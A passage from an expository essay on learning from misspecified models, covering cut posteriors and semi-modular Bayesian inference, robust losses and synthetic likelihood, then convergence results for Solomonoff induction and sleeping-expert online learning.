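In one experiment, researchers gave 20 rats the sedative midazolam and took up to 15 blood samples and up to 49 brain activity readings from each. For one rat, the model of drug concentration fitted the blood samples well on its own but badly when analysts estimated it together with the model of the brain's response. The brain readings outnumbered the blood samples and shifted the estimated concentrations to suit the response model. When analysts cut the influence of the brain readings on the concentration estimates, those estimates matched the blood samples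 again, and the response model still fitted the brain readings adequately.

The problem almost disappeared when the analysts fitted all 20 rats jointly, presumably because the other rats' data showed which concentrations were realistic. They also tried cutting in different places. When they fixed each rat's concentrations from its blood samples, the response model fitted considerably worse than in the full analysis. When they fixed only the average and spread across rats and let the brain readings determine each rat's own values, the response model fitted substantially better. But each rat then had two sets of concentration parameters that could be inconsistent, and the estimated concentration needed for half the maximum effect rose by about 30%.

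Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, uses an example from cancer research. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical cancer, and surveys in 13 countries measured how common the high-risk types were among women aged 55 to 64. Cancer registries supplied the number of cases in the same populations. The first module estimates each country's HPV prevalence from its survey. The second assumes that

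log(cancer rate) = θ₁ + θ₂ × prevalence

This straight-line relationship is speculative, so Plummer cuts its influence on the prevalence estimates. The full and cut posteriors for the slope θ₂ barely overlap.

Jacob and colleagues found that the full model was about 10 nats worse than the first module alone at predicting the survey results, while the cut posterior was roughly 110 nats worse than the full model at predicting the cancer counts. The full model can move a country's estimated prevalence away from its survey result to bring the country closer to the line. That improves the fit to the cancer counts, but it is a poor reason to revise the prevalence. The cut prevents this revision but doesn't correct the line, so the slope still depends on a doubtful formula.

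Jacob and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, some of whom received a treatment that had no effect. The treated people differed from the untreated. The first module estimated each person's chance of treatment from six characteristics. The second used a wrong model of the outcome to compare treated and untreated people with similar chances of treatment. The cut posterior for the treatment effect was centred close to the true value of zero, while the full posterior was shifted towards a negative effect.

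### When the sampler misses its target

Computing a cut posterior is harder than it looks from the formula. Analysts usually explore a posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk through parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The "cut" function in the software package OpenBUGS changes this walk so that it updates φ using only the trusted data, then θ using the current φ and the suspect data.

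Plummer warns that this procedure generally doesn't reach the cut posterior. It would if each update of θ were a fresh draw from p(θ | φ, w), but most samplers instead move a short distance from the old θ, a value that suited the old φ. With a cut, the final distribution depends on the type of step the sampler takes, which it doesn't in ordinary sampling.

The biased readings show the size of the effect. Suppose a sampler draws a new φ each time, then updates the bias by a step that keeps a fixed fraction of its old distance from its new mean, and adds enough noise to keep the right spread. If φ stayed fixed, steps of this kind would sample the bias correctly for any fraction below 1. With φ changing every time, the results are:

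| Fraction of the old distance kept | Standard deviation of the sampled bias |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 0.037 |

Only the first row is right. The others understate the uncertainty, and running the sampler for longer doesn't change them.

Plummer found the same problem in the HPV example. Three of OpenBUGS's update methods converged to three different distributions for the slope. Plummer ran each method twice from different starting points, and the two runs agreed, so a standard convergence check would not have detected the problem. The method closest to the right answer wasn't OpenBUGS's default.

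One remedy is *multiple imputation*. The analyst draws many values of φ from p(φ | z), runs a separate analysis of θ for each, and pools the results. Plummer used 1,000 draws to estimate the slope's distribution accurately. Twenty draws with a normal approximation captured its centre and width but were less accurate in the tails. About 98% of the uncertainty in the slope came from the prevalence estimates, so a method that mishandled this uncertainty could be badly wrong.

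Another remedy is to update θ many times after each change in φ. In the example above, 50 updates that each keep 0.9 of the old distance would raise the standard deviation from 0.037 to 0.095. Plummer also suggests moving φ from its old value to its new one in a series of small steps, and updating θ at each. The results for the HPV data kept changing as the number of steps rose, and appeared to settle between 64 and 128 steps. This method is approximate, and the analyst has to check that there are enough steps.

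*Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (Yu, Nott and Smith, 2021) replaces the random walk with a search for the best approximation in a simpler family of distributions. This avoids computing the feedback term, and the paper reports that it is about ten times faster or more. But on the biased readings, a family that treats φ and the bias as independent understated the uncertainty about the bias, much as plugging in a single value of φ does.

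### Cutting part of the way

If the suspect data are only slightly wrong, they may still help to estimate φ. In 2020, Carmona and Nicholls proposed *semi-modular inference*, which lets some of the feedback through. As Nott and colleagues describe it, the learner raises the suspect likelihood to a power γ between 0 and 1 when estimating φ:

p_γ(φ) ∝ p(φ | z) × ∫ p(w | φ, θ)^γ p(θ | φ) dθ

The learner then estimates θ given φ, with the suspect likelihood at full weight. Setting γ to 0 gives the cut posterior, and setting it to 1 gives the full posterior. Unlike a learning rate applied to the whole model, γ doesn't reduce the weight of the trusted data.

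In the biased-data example, the feedback term has variance 0.01 + 0.001/γ, which gives:

| γ | Estimate of φ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.082 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.096 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

Halving the weight of the suspect data, by raising the likelihood of the biased readings to the power 1/2, would reduce the estimate only from 0.476 to 0.455. The fault is in the prior for the bias, which keeps its full strength. The analyst would have to reduce the 1,000 readings to the equivalent of a few before the prior stopped mattering.

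The best γ depends on the size of the true bias. These are the root-mean-square errors in φ over repeated samples:

| True bias | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Best partial cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.055 (γ = 1) |
| 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.090 (γ ≈ 0.03) |
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.100 | 0.100 (γ ≈ 0.001) |

A partial cut reduces the error by about 10% when the bias is 0.2 and makes almost no difference when the bias is 1. The improvement at 0.2 also requires knowing the bias beforehand, because the difference between the two sample averages estimates it only to within about 0.1.

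Analysts choose γ by how well the resulting posterior predicts held-out data, or by testing for conflict between the modules. Nott and colleagues doubt that any one method will be best for every problem. Analysts who use a predictive score also have to specify which data it covers, because in Jacob and colleagues' examples, scoring predictions of φ's own data led to the opposite choice from scoring predictions of the suspect data.

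Some versions have several parameters. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) concerns models that describe each variable's distribution separately from the dependence between variables. It searches over several influence parameters at once and finds that treating them as continuous makes choosing their values much simpler. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes a two-parameter family of posteriors that also ranges from the cut posterior to the full one.

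Nott and colleagues describe another approach, a weighted average of the cut and full posteriors for φ, which is easier to compute. With the best weight, it is provably more accurate than either posterior under certain large-sample conditions, which involve a trade-off between a small bias and a lower variance. When the conflict is as large as in the main example, an equal mixture has one peak near 0 and a second, incorrect peak near 0.476.

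### Replacing the suspect likelihood

An analyst can also keep the feedback but change how the learner scores the suspect data. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, combine the two approaches. Without a cut, their posterior has the form

prior × p(z | φ) × exp(−ν × loss of (φ, θ) on w)

A posterior built from a loss in this way is called a *Gibbs posterior*. The trusted module keeps its ordinary likelihood, usually with a learning rate of 1, while the suspect module has its own rate ν. If the cut and full posteriors disagree, Frazier and Nott suggest investigating the fault by trying different losses for the suspect module to see whether one removes the disagreement.

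Jewson reviews losses that limit the influence of outliers. One comes from the *β-divergence*, an alternative to KL divergence. If a hypothesis gives observation y a density f(y), the loss is

−f(y)^β / β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f(x)^(1+β) dx

As β approaches zero, this loss becomes log loss, apart from a constant. When β > 0, the first term is never positive, so an outlier can add only a bounded loss, unlike under log loss. For a normal model with fixed variance, the second term doesn't depend on the mean, so the mean that minimises the loss is an average of the observations weighted by f(y)^β.

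In the earlier example where 1% of measurements were recording errors at 100, log loss moved the best mean from 0 to 1. With β = 0.5, a measurement three standard deviations from the centre has about a tenth of the weight of one at the centre, and the errors at 100 have practically none, so the best mean is 0. But when the model is right, the estimate's variance is about 19% higher than under log loss, so the analyst needs about 19% more data for the same accuracy.

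A robust loss wouldn't help with the biased readings, however, because robust losses deal with a minority of bad observations. All 1,000 readings are shifted by the same amount, so there are no outliers, and any sensible loss would still place their centre at 1. A cut can deal with a source that is wrong as a whole.

Because such a loss has no natural scale, the analyst also has to calibrate ν, with the same difficulties as in choosing η.

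### Summaries that the model can't match

Another way to isolate a fault is to discard the features of the data that the model can't reproduce. In *restricted likelihood* methods, the learner conditions on a summary of the data, such as a robust estimate of the average, instead of on every observation. Nott and colleagues tried this on data from an experiment on insect damage to carrots, which included one extreme outlier. Reducing the outlier's influence shifted the posterior slightly and left its width about the same.

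Summaries are also common in *simulation-based inference*, where a scientist can simulate data from a model but can't compute the likelihood. One method, *synthetic likelihood*, simulates many datasets for each parameter value and computes summaries of each dataset. It then scores the observed summaries with a normal distribution that has the mean and covariance of the simulated summaries. This can go wrong when the summaries are *incompatible*, meaning that no parameter value gives the right expected value for all of them.

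Suppose a scientist models 100 counts with a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both λ. The observed counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. If the scientist summarizes the data by the sample mean and variance, synthetic likelihood is highest at a λ of about 2.37, roughly two and a half standard errors above the sample mean. The mismatch in the variance has distorted the estimate, which would have been right if the scientist had used only the sample mean.

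Frazier and Drovandi's remedy, as Nott and colleagues describe it, is to add an *adjustment parameter* for each summary. In one version, the expected value of summary i becomes

simulated mean + γᵢ × simulated standard deviation

These γᵢ are different from the γ of semi-modular inference. The prior keeps each γᵢ near zero but has heavy tails, so it allows a large adjustment if the data support one. In the Poisson example, adjusting the variance by about six standard deviations accounts for the mismatch, and the estimate of λ returns to about 2. A second version inflates the variance of a summary instead of shifting its mean.

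The adjustments also help to locate the fault. If a summary is compatible with the model, the posterior for its γᵢ stays close to the prior, so a large change identifies a summary that the model can't match. But there are always more parameters than summaries, so the choice between explanations depends on the prior. In the Poisson example, a λ of 4 with an adjusted mean would also fit, but the adjustment would be ten standard deviations instead of six. The prior favours the smaller adjustment, although nothing in the summaries shows that the mean is more trustworthy.

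### What a cut costs

The cut posterior is a valid probability distribution, but it doesn't come from applying Bayes' rule to any part of the model's joint distribution that includes all the data. Plummer concludes that it can't represent the coherent beliefs of any one person. It might represent a consensus between two people who see different data and exchange only summaries, which is how scientists often work. Yu and colleagues justify the cut posterior as the distribution closest to the full posterior in KL divergence among all those that keep p(φ | z).

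Neither argument guarantees that the intervals are right. Nott and colleagues cite work by Pompe and Jacob showing that cut posteriors don't generally have accurate coverage in repeated samples, and that dependence between the two modules' data can make coverage worse. Pompe and Jacob propose a form of resampling to correct this.

Incoherence matters less if the cut stands in for a better model that would be tedious to write. In the biased-data example, ordinary Bayesian inference with a vaguer prior would give nearly the same answer for φ and a more accurate estimate of the bias. Correcting the model in this way is preferable when the analyst can identify the bad assumption, but a cut is more useful when the analyst distrusts a module and can't say what is wrong with it.

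A more practical objection is that a cut discards information. If the second source of readings had no bias, an analyst using the cut would need more than three times as many unbiased readings to match the full posterior's accuracy. The cut gives a lower average squared error only when the bias exceeds about 0.18 in either direction.

Yu and colleagues propose deciding whether to cut by comparing how far the suspect data move the posterior for φ with the movement expected if the model were right. In the example with a bias of 1, a movement as large as the one observed would have a probability of about 5×10⁻¹² under a correct model. With a bias of 0.2, cutting is already better on average, but a test at the 5% level would detect the conflict in only about one sample in five. An analyst with good reason to distrust a source therefore shouldn't wait for the test to detect a conflict.

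Cutting also requires the analyst to know which module is sound. If the analyst in the example had trusted the 1,000 biased readings and cut the feedback from the others, the estimate of φ would have been 1 ± 0.032, more than 30 standard deviations from the truth. The full posterior's estimate of 0.476 is closer to the truth and less certain.

When a model has more than two modules, the analyst has to rank them by how much they trust each one. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) gives rules for dividing a model into modules that can each support a Bayesian analysis on their own, and for splitting these further. One of its examples pairs a large health study that records only a rough substitute for each person's exposure with a small, careful study that records the exposure itself. The rules show what each study can estimate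 alone, but the analyst judges the small study more reliable because they know how its researchers collected the data.

The same requirement applies to the two-bit example. If the learner chooses between A and B using the second bits alone, it soon favours A and keeps the copying rule. But this works only if the analyst already knows that the second bit is the one worth modelling. If the analyst used the first bits instead, the learner would choose B and lose the rule.

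## Using every computable hypothesis

Adding hypothesis C to the two-bit example saved the copying rule but, like a cut, it required knowing which bit was worth modelling. An analyst who doesn't know this could try including every hypothesis a computer can run. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind in 1964. It learns rules like copying even when the rest of the data follow no pattern a computer could produce, though it may learn them slowly. Nobody has shown that it always learns rules that involve chance.

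### Weighting programs by length

*Solomonoff induction* predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. Its hypotheses are binary programs that print bits and can't erase them. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each of its bits. A particular program of length ℓ then has probability 2^(−ℓ), which is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. M(x) is the probability that the output of such a random program starts with the string of bits x. After seeing x, the learner predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), which is Bayes' rule with a prior that favours short programs.

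A computer language with only four programs is enough to show the calculation:

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 00, then nothing more |
| 110 | 1/8 | 001001… |
| 111 | 1/8 | 111111… |

After the learner sees 00, three programs remain, with a total weight of 7/8. A program with weight 1/2 prints 0 next, and one with weight 1/8 prints 1, so the forecasts are 4/7 for 0 and 1/7 for 1. The remaining 2/7 belongs to the third program, which has stopped printing. M is therefore a *semimeasure*, which is like a probability distribution except that the forecasts at each step can add up to less than one. *Normalisation* divides each forecast by their sum so that they add up to one, which gives 4/5 and 1/5 here.

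In a real programming language, the learner can't leave out the programs that stop, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program will print another bit. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But the forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, so its approximation can move up or down, and nobody can tell how close it is to the true value.

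Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why a cleverer design couldn't avoid this problem. For any forecaster that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the forecaster's log loss is at least 0.69 nats on every bit. Any practical approximation to Solomonoff induction therefore fails on some computable sequence.

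### When a program describes the whole sequence

Suppose a k-bit program prints the whole sequence. It contributes 2^(−k) to M(x) at every step, so the learner's total log loss never exceeds k ln 2. If the learner gives the correct bit a probability of 1 − e, its log loss is at least e, so the errors e also add up to at most k ln 2. For a 100-bit program, this bound is about 69 over the infinite sequence, plus a constant that depends on the programming language.

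The sequence can also be random, as long as some program computes its probabilities. M's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the standard bound on the expected sum of squared differences, which is about 0.35k plus a constant. Convergence with probability 1 still allows exceptions, and *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) describes a version of M that forecasts badly on one sequence even though it passes every computable test for fair coin tosses.

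Different programming languages also give different versions of M. Their forecasts all converge to the true probabilities when the source is computable, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions there are sequences on which the forecasts never come to agree.

Suppose each even bit in a sequence copies the odd bit before it. If the odd bits are fair coin tosses, "toss a coin, then copy" is a short program for the whole source, and the standard guarantee applies. If the odd bits come from no computable source, the guarantee doesn't apply, even though, as Lattimore and colleagues point out, a child would soon spot the rule. Their practical example is a sequence of images of characters, each followed by the character's code. A simple rule may connect each code to its image, but there may be no simple program, or no program at all, that generates the images.

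### Rivals and their repaired versions

"Toss a coin, then copy" is in the hypothesis class whatever the odd bits are, and after n pairs its log loss is n ln 2. M's total loss can exceed this by no more than a constant, so

total error on the copies ≤ constant + (n ln 2 − M's loss on the odd bits)

If M predicts the odd bits no better than a coin toss, its total error on the copies stays below a fixed limit. But if M can partly predict the odd bits, a hypothesis that predicts them well and copies badly could gain weight, just as B beat A in the two-bit example by being better on the other bit.

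In this class, however, every such rival has a repaired version, a program that runs the rival but replaces each even-numbered bit with a copy of the bit before it. Suppose the repair adds 10 bits to the program. Whenever the rival prints a wrong copy, the repaired version prints the right one, with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The right bit therefore always has at least 1/1,024 of the weight of the wrong bit. A much smaller class could also have this property if, for each of its hypotheses, it contained a repaired version with a similar prior probability.

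That guarantee is still very weak, since it allows the learner to give the wrong bit a probability of 99.9% every time. A program is eliminated as soon as it prints a wrong copy, but another that has obeyed the rule until then could take its place, as in the example of the infinite list of lucky classifiers. Proving that the errors vanish requires showing that the supply of such programs dwindles.

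### Why the normalised learner finds the rule

Lattimore and colleagues proved that it does for a large class of rules, the *total computable* ones. Such a rule is a program that takes the bits so far and always halts, either predicting the next bit or making no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are right, then normalised M's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 at the positions where the rule makes a prediction, whatever the other bits are.

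The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a program that prints the true sequence up to some point and then a bit that breaks the rule. Since the rule always halts, a computer can check the output and detect the first violation. Stop the program there.
2. The program now prints one finite string and halts. It needs no extra instruction about where to stop, because the violation marks the end. These shortened programs are *prefix-free*, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another, so their weights add up to at most 1 over all possible strings.
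3. Let m(y) be the total weight of prefix-free programs that print exactly y and halt. The weight that M gives to the string with the wrong last bit is then at most a constant times m of that string. Flipping the last bit takes only a short extra instruction, so it is also at most a constant times m of the correct string.
4. The normalised probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times m(x)/M(x), where x is the true sequence up to and including that position. This ratio goes to zero along every infinite sequence.

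The last step is easiest to see for a sequence of zeros. One short program prints zeros forever, so M stays above a fixed level however long the string is. A program that prints exactly n zeros has to specify n, which takes about 20 bits for a typical number near a million, so m is around a million times smaller. The proof needs m/M to approach zero for every sequence. For this, Lattimore and colleagues relied on a 2010 result by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky that they had only as a private communication.

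They also extended the theorem to any rule that halts on every beginning of the actual sequence, even if it doesn't halt on other inputs. For example, a sequence might list programs that each print at least one bit, and follow each program with the first bit of its output. The rule "run the program and predict its first output bit" would never halt on some other programs, but it halts on all of these, so the normalised learner finds it.

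### Where the missing probability goes

Normalising M matters. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence that obeys the copying rule but on which the probability that unnormalised M assigns to the correct copy doesn't converge to 1.

The first step is to find a string z such that M assigns almost no probability to either continuation. The procedure fixes a number n, starts with z empty, and approximates M from below. Whenever one possible next bit turns out to have a weight above 2^(−n), the procedure adds the other bit to z. Each addition excludes at least 2^(−n) of weight, so there can be fewer than 2^n additions. When the additions stop, the two possible continuations of z have a combined weight of at most 2 × 2^(−n).

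But z itself has a much larger weight, because a short program can carry out this search and print each bit of z as it finds it. The program needs only the value of n, so its weight is at least about 1/n², up to a constant. After printing the last bit of z, it keeps searching forever and prints nothing more. With n = 30, the two continuations together have only about two millionths of the weight of z, again up to a constant, and the rest belongs to programs that print nothing after z.

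The odd bits of the final sequence are such strings joined end to end, with n rising fast enough that the earlier strings make no difference. Each even bit copies the bit before it. Another short program takes the output of the search and prints each bit twice, but it prints the second copy only when the next bit arrives. When the search stalls, this program stalls just before printing a copy. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore assigns a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending there.

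This failure is mild, because M's forecast for the correct copy never falls below some positive constant, and the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible compared with the right one's. A forecaster who knows that another bit is coming can normalise M's forecast. This is no harder, since neither the original nor the normalised forecast can be computed exactly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who define M more broadly, think that the failure occurs for some versions of M but not for all.

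Normalisation also affects confirmation. Leike and Hutter found in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that if the learner observes any computable sequence compatible with all ravens being black, its belief in that hypothesis falls infinitely often without normalisation but only finitely often with it.

### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 proof gave no rate of convergence because it depended on a result that Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find in any public source. In October 2026 they published a different proof that does give a rate. They show that, for a rule with a k-bit program, the squared errors of the normalised M, summed over all the positions the rule fixes, total at most a constant times k⁴ × 4^k. A sum of infinitely many squared errors can be finite only if the errors go to zero, so the bound also proves convergence without the unpublished step.

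The proof treats the problem as a game. Alice gradually reveals how much weight M puts on breaking the rule at each point, with a total of at most 1. Bob has one unit of probability to distribute over the sequences that obey the rule, and he wants his probability at each point to be large compared with Alice's weight there. For a chosen number C, he waits until some path has C points where Alice's weight is more than 1/C of his probability. He then adds just enough probability along that path to bring Alice's weight at one of these points back to 1/C of his probability there.

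If Bob adds an amount δ, the excess of Alice's weight over 1/C of his probability falls by δ/C at each of the C points, or δ in total. Since the excess can't total more than 1, he never runs out of probability to add. After his moves, every path has fewer than C points where the ratio of Alice's weight to his probability is above 1/C. If this held for every C at once, the largest ratio on a path would be at most 1, the second largest at most 1/2, the third at most 1/3, and so on. The sum of these bounds grows without limit, like a logarithm, but the sum of their squares is at most about 1.64. Playing for every C at once makes the bounds somewhat worse, but the sum of squares stays finite.

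Bob's strategy is computable, so his distribution is one of the hypotheses in M, with a weight of roughly 2^(−k). The ratios for M can be larger than Bob's by a factor of about 2^k, which makes the bound exponential. Nobody knows whether a polynomial bound holds for all total computable rules.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also show that the plain sum of the errors can diverge. Even for the rule "every second bit is 0", there are strings of increasing length N on which the errors add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)². Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether the sum is always at most a constant times the rule's complexity, and this result shows that it isn't. But this lower bound grows extremely slowly, rising by only about a third between a million bits and a trillion.

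If the learner guesses each bit at random according to its own probabilities, its expected number of wrong guesses equals the sum of the errors. For the rule above, no single bound on that number holds for every sequence. If the learner instead always guesses the more probable bit, each wrong guess requires an error of at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squared errors. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most four times the bound on that sum for every sequence that obeys the rule.

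### Classification with arbitrary inputs

In *online classification*, a learner predicts the label of each input and then sees the correct one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films using their video files. The rule for this is fairly simple, but a program that generates realistic films must be very complex. The standard bound depends on the length of a program that generates the films and labels together, so it gives no guarantee if no such program exists.

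Their bound for classifiers doesn't depend on the inputs at all, so an adversary could choose the films. If a k-bit program computes the correct label within some fixed computable time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. Leaving out all the unknown constants, the bounds compare like this:

| Program length in bits, k | Whole sequence computable (sum of errors) | Classifier with a time limit (sum of squared errors) | Any total computable rule (sum of squared errors) |
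|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 120,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 14 | 2.8 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 69 | 1.9 billion | 2 × 10⁶⁸ |

Only the growth down each column is meaningful, because the omitted constants may be large and the constant for classifiers depends on the time limit. These are all upper bounds, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

Classifiers are easier because they all predict at the same positions, so the learner can take a majority vote on each label. Suppose one of 1,024 classifiers is always right, and the learner follows the majority of those that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining classifiers, so it makes at most 10 mistakes, whatever the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use this *halving* idea to sort 2^k candidates into about k groups, which replaces the exponential factor with a polynomial one.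 General rules may predict at different positions, so the learner can't take the same vote. The time limit lets the proof list the candidates without waiting forever for a program that never halts.

A learner that is told which bits are inputs can do much better. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a version of M that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. An input then doesn't change the weight of any hypothesis, and the argument for a fully computable sequence applies to the labels alone. The errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of the classifier's program, with no time limit. For a 10,000-bit film classifier, the bound is about 6,900 plus the constant, however complicated the films are. On some inputs, ordinary M's errors add up to more than any fixed limit, even if the correct label is always 0.

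Discriminative learners have this same advantage over generative ones, even when the generative learner considers every computable hypothesis. An analyst who knows which bits are labels should therefore use that knowledge. Ordinary M is useful in theory because it finds the predictable bits without being given their positions.

### Rules that the theorems don't cover

Suppose each even bit copies the one before it with probability 0.9, independently of everything else, while the odd bits remain arbitrary. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that the learner's forecasts converge to the right probability in a similar case, where the even bits are tosses of a biased coin. The 2011 proof doesn't extend to such rules because it uses a violation of the rule to mark the end of a program's output, and neither value of the next bit violates a probabilistic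 rule. In November 2026, Kusum still described the question as unresolved for the ordinary predictor.

Rules that sometimes fail to halt are another gap. For example, suppose the nth bit of a sequence is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. A rule can correctly predict every 1 by running the program until it halts. On the 0s, the rule runs forever, so it never outputs a prediction or indicates that it has none. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules, because a computer can no longer detect when a program's output first breaks the rule. The 2026 bounds don't cover these rules either.

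In the forum post *Two questions about Solomonoff induction*, Garrabrant asked whether M's forecast will converge to r when a coin lands heads with probability r and no program can compute r. One commenter suggested that it should, because Laplace's rule, which estimates r as (number of heads + 1)/(number of tosses + 2), is computable and does converge.

For almost every r, this follows from the standard guarantee. Suppose r is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and then the coin is tossed. Laplace's rule gives the correct forecasts for this two-stage process, so the process as a whole has a computable source. M's forecasts therefore converge to those of Laplace's rule, which converge to r, with probability 1 over both the draw and the tosses. Any exceptional values of r must have a total length of zero. Since almost all numbers are uncomputable, this covers nearly every case in the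 question, but it can't confirm the answer for any particular r.

Even for an exceptional r, M can't be badly wrong very often. After n tosses, the expected total log loss of Laplace's rule is only about ½ ln n higher than that of the true probability, and M's is at most a constant higher than that of Laplace's rule. So the share of tosses on which M's forecast is off by more than a fixed amount, however small, goes to zero.

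In Garrabrant's other, harder question, the odd bits are fair coin tosses, and an adversary who has seen all the earlier bits chooses each even bit, perhaps in a way that no program could reproduce. Whether the forecast for the coin tosses will converge to one half is a special case of the question about rules that involve chance. Commenters on the post cited the 2011 theorem but gave no proof.

Two kinds of adversary are harmless. If a program can carry out the adversary's strategy, the whole source is computable and the standard guarantee applies. If the adversary always picks the bit to which M assigns the lower probability, M's loss is at least ln 2 on each of those bits. M's total loss can exceed that of a forecaster that gives every bit probability one half by at most a constant, so its extra loss on the coin tosses is also bounded by that constant, and its forecasts for them converge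 to one half.

The adversary could therefore do harm only by using an uncomputable strategy and also letting M predict some of its bits. Hypotheses that predicted those bits well but were wrong about the coin might then keep gaining weight. If the class contained a hypothesis that used M's own forecasts for the adversary's bits and one half for the coin tosses, M's expected extra loss on the coin tosses would be at most a constant. But no program can compute M's forecasts, so this hypothesis isn't in the class. Kusum solves this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and proves that the resulting learner's forecasts for the coin converge to one half.

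## Using hypotheses that describe only part of the data

In the repairs so far, each hypothesis still assigns a probability to everything the learner observes, so the learner in the two-bit example lost the copying rule along with A's bad account of the first bit. A more direct repair is to allow hypotheses that make no prediction about the first bit.

The learner then needs a fair way to score hypotheses that predict different things. The solution is to compare each hypothesis with the learner's own forecasts, using only the bits that the hypothesis predicts. If the learner added up each hypothesis's losses instead, one that never made a prediction would have no loss and would always score best.

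### Experts that can sleep

In online learning, a learner often combines the forecasts of several *experts*, which can be any forecasting rules. In 1997 Blum proposed letting experts abstain, and Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, developed the idea. An expert is awake when it makes a forecast and asleep when it doesn't. The learner's forecast is the average of the awake experts' forecasts, weighted by how much the learner trusts each one. After seeing the outcome, the learner updates the weight of each awake expert:

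new weight = old weight × (expert's probability for the outcome) / (learner's probability for the outcome)

The weights of sleeping experts stay the same.

Suppose the learner splits hypothesis A from the two-bit example into two experts. The first-bit rule is awake only on first bits and assigns probability 0.95 to a 1. The copying rule is awake only on second bits and assigns probability 0.9 to a copy. A third expert, the coin, is always awake and assigns probability 0.5 to each value of every bit. All three start with equal weight.

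| Round | Outcome | Learner's probability for it | First-bit rule | Copying rule | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | First bit is 0 | 0.275 | 0.061 | 0.333 (asleep) | 0.606 |
| 2 | Second bit copies it | 0.642 | 0.061 (asleep) | 0.467 | 0.472 |
| 3 | Next first bit is 1 | 0.551 | 0.104 | 0.467 (asleep) | 0.428 |

In round 1 the two awake experts are the first-bit rule, which gives the outcome a probability of 0.05, and the coin, which gives it 0.5. The average is 0.275, so the first-bit rule's weight falls to 0.05/0.275 of what it was, and the coin's weight rises by the same amount. The copying rule keeps its weight, whereas with the original hypotheses A and B this one bit would have cut its odds tenfold. The coin's success on first bits can still lower the copying rule's weight relative to the coin's, but only to a limited extent, because the coin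 can gain no more than the first-bit rule loses.

The weights always add up to 1 and the copying rule's weight starts at 1/3, so its updates can multiply that weight by at most 3 over all the rounds when it is awake. The logarithm of this factor is the learner's total log loss on second bits minus the copying rule's, so the learner's loss can exceed the copying rule's by at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. After 1,000 pairs that all match, the copying rule has a loss of 105.4 nats on the second bits, so the learner's is at most 106.5, compared with 693 for the coin. The ln 3 bound holds for any sequence of first bits, even one that an adversary chooses.

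With N experts of equal initial weight, the limit is ln N. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, prove similar bounds for other losses. For squared error, the excess is at most half of ln N.

A sleeping expert is equivalent to one that makes exactly the learner's forecast. The ratio in that expert's update would be 1, so its weight would stay the same, and including it in the average wouldn't change the forecast. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), a paper on combining weather forecasts, describes sleeping experts this way.

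Sleeping experts can also reduce computation. Suppose a learner predicts each bit from the previous five. Five bits can form 32 patterns, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, tables that list a prediction for every pattern. Freund and colleagues replace these tables with 64 experts, each awake after only one pattern and always predicting the same bit. Only two are awake at a time, and the guarantee is as good as with all 4.3 billion tables. Their practical example is sorting news articles by topic, where an expert can be awake only when a particular word appears. This suits a vocabulary of about 100,000 words because most words appear in few articles. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) builds on a method by Tosh and Hsu that uses sleeping experts to predict well for many groups at once.

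### When choosing the time isn't enough

A sleeping expert can choose when to make a forecast, but while awake it has to give a probability to every possible outcome. In an example from Kosoy, each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the rule is that the next one will be odd. An expert with this rule has to divide its probability between 1 and 3, even if it has no basis for choosing the split.

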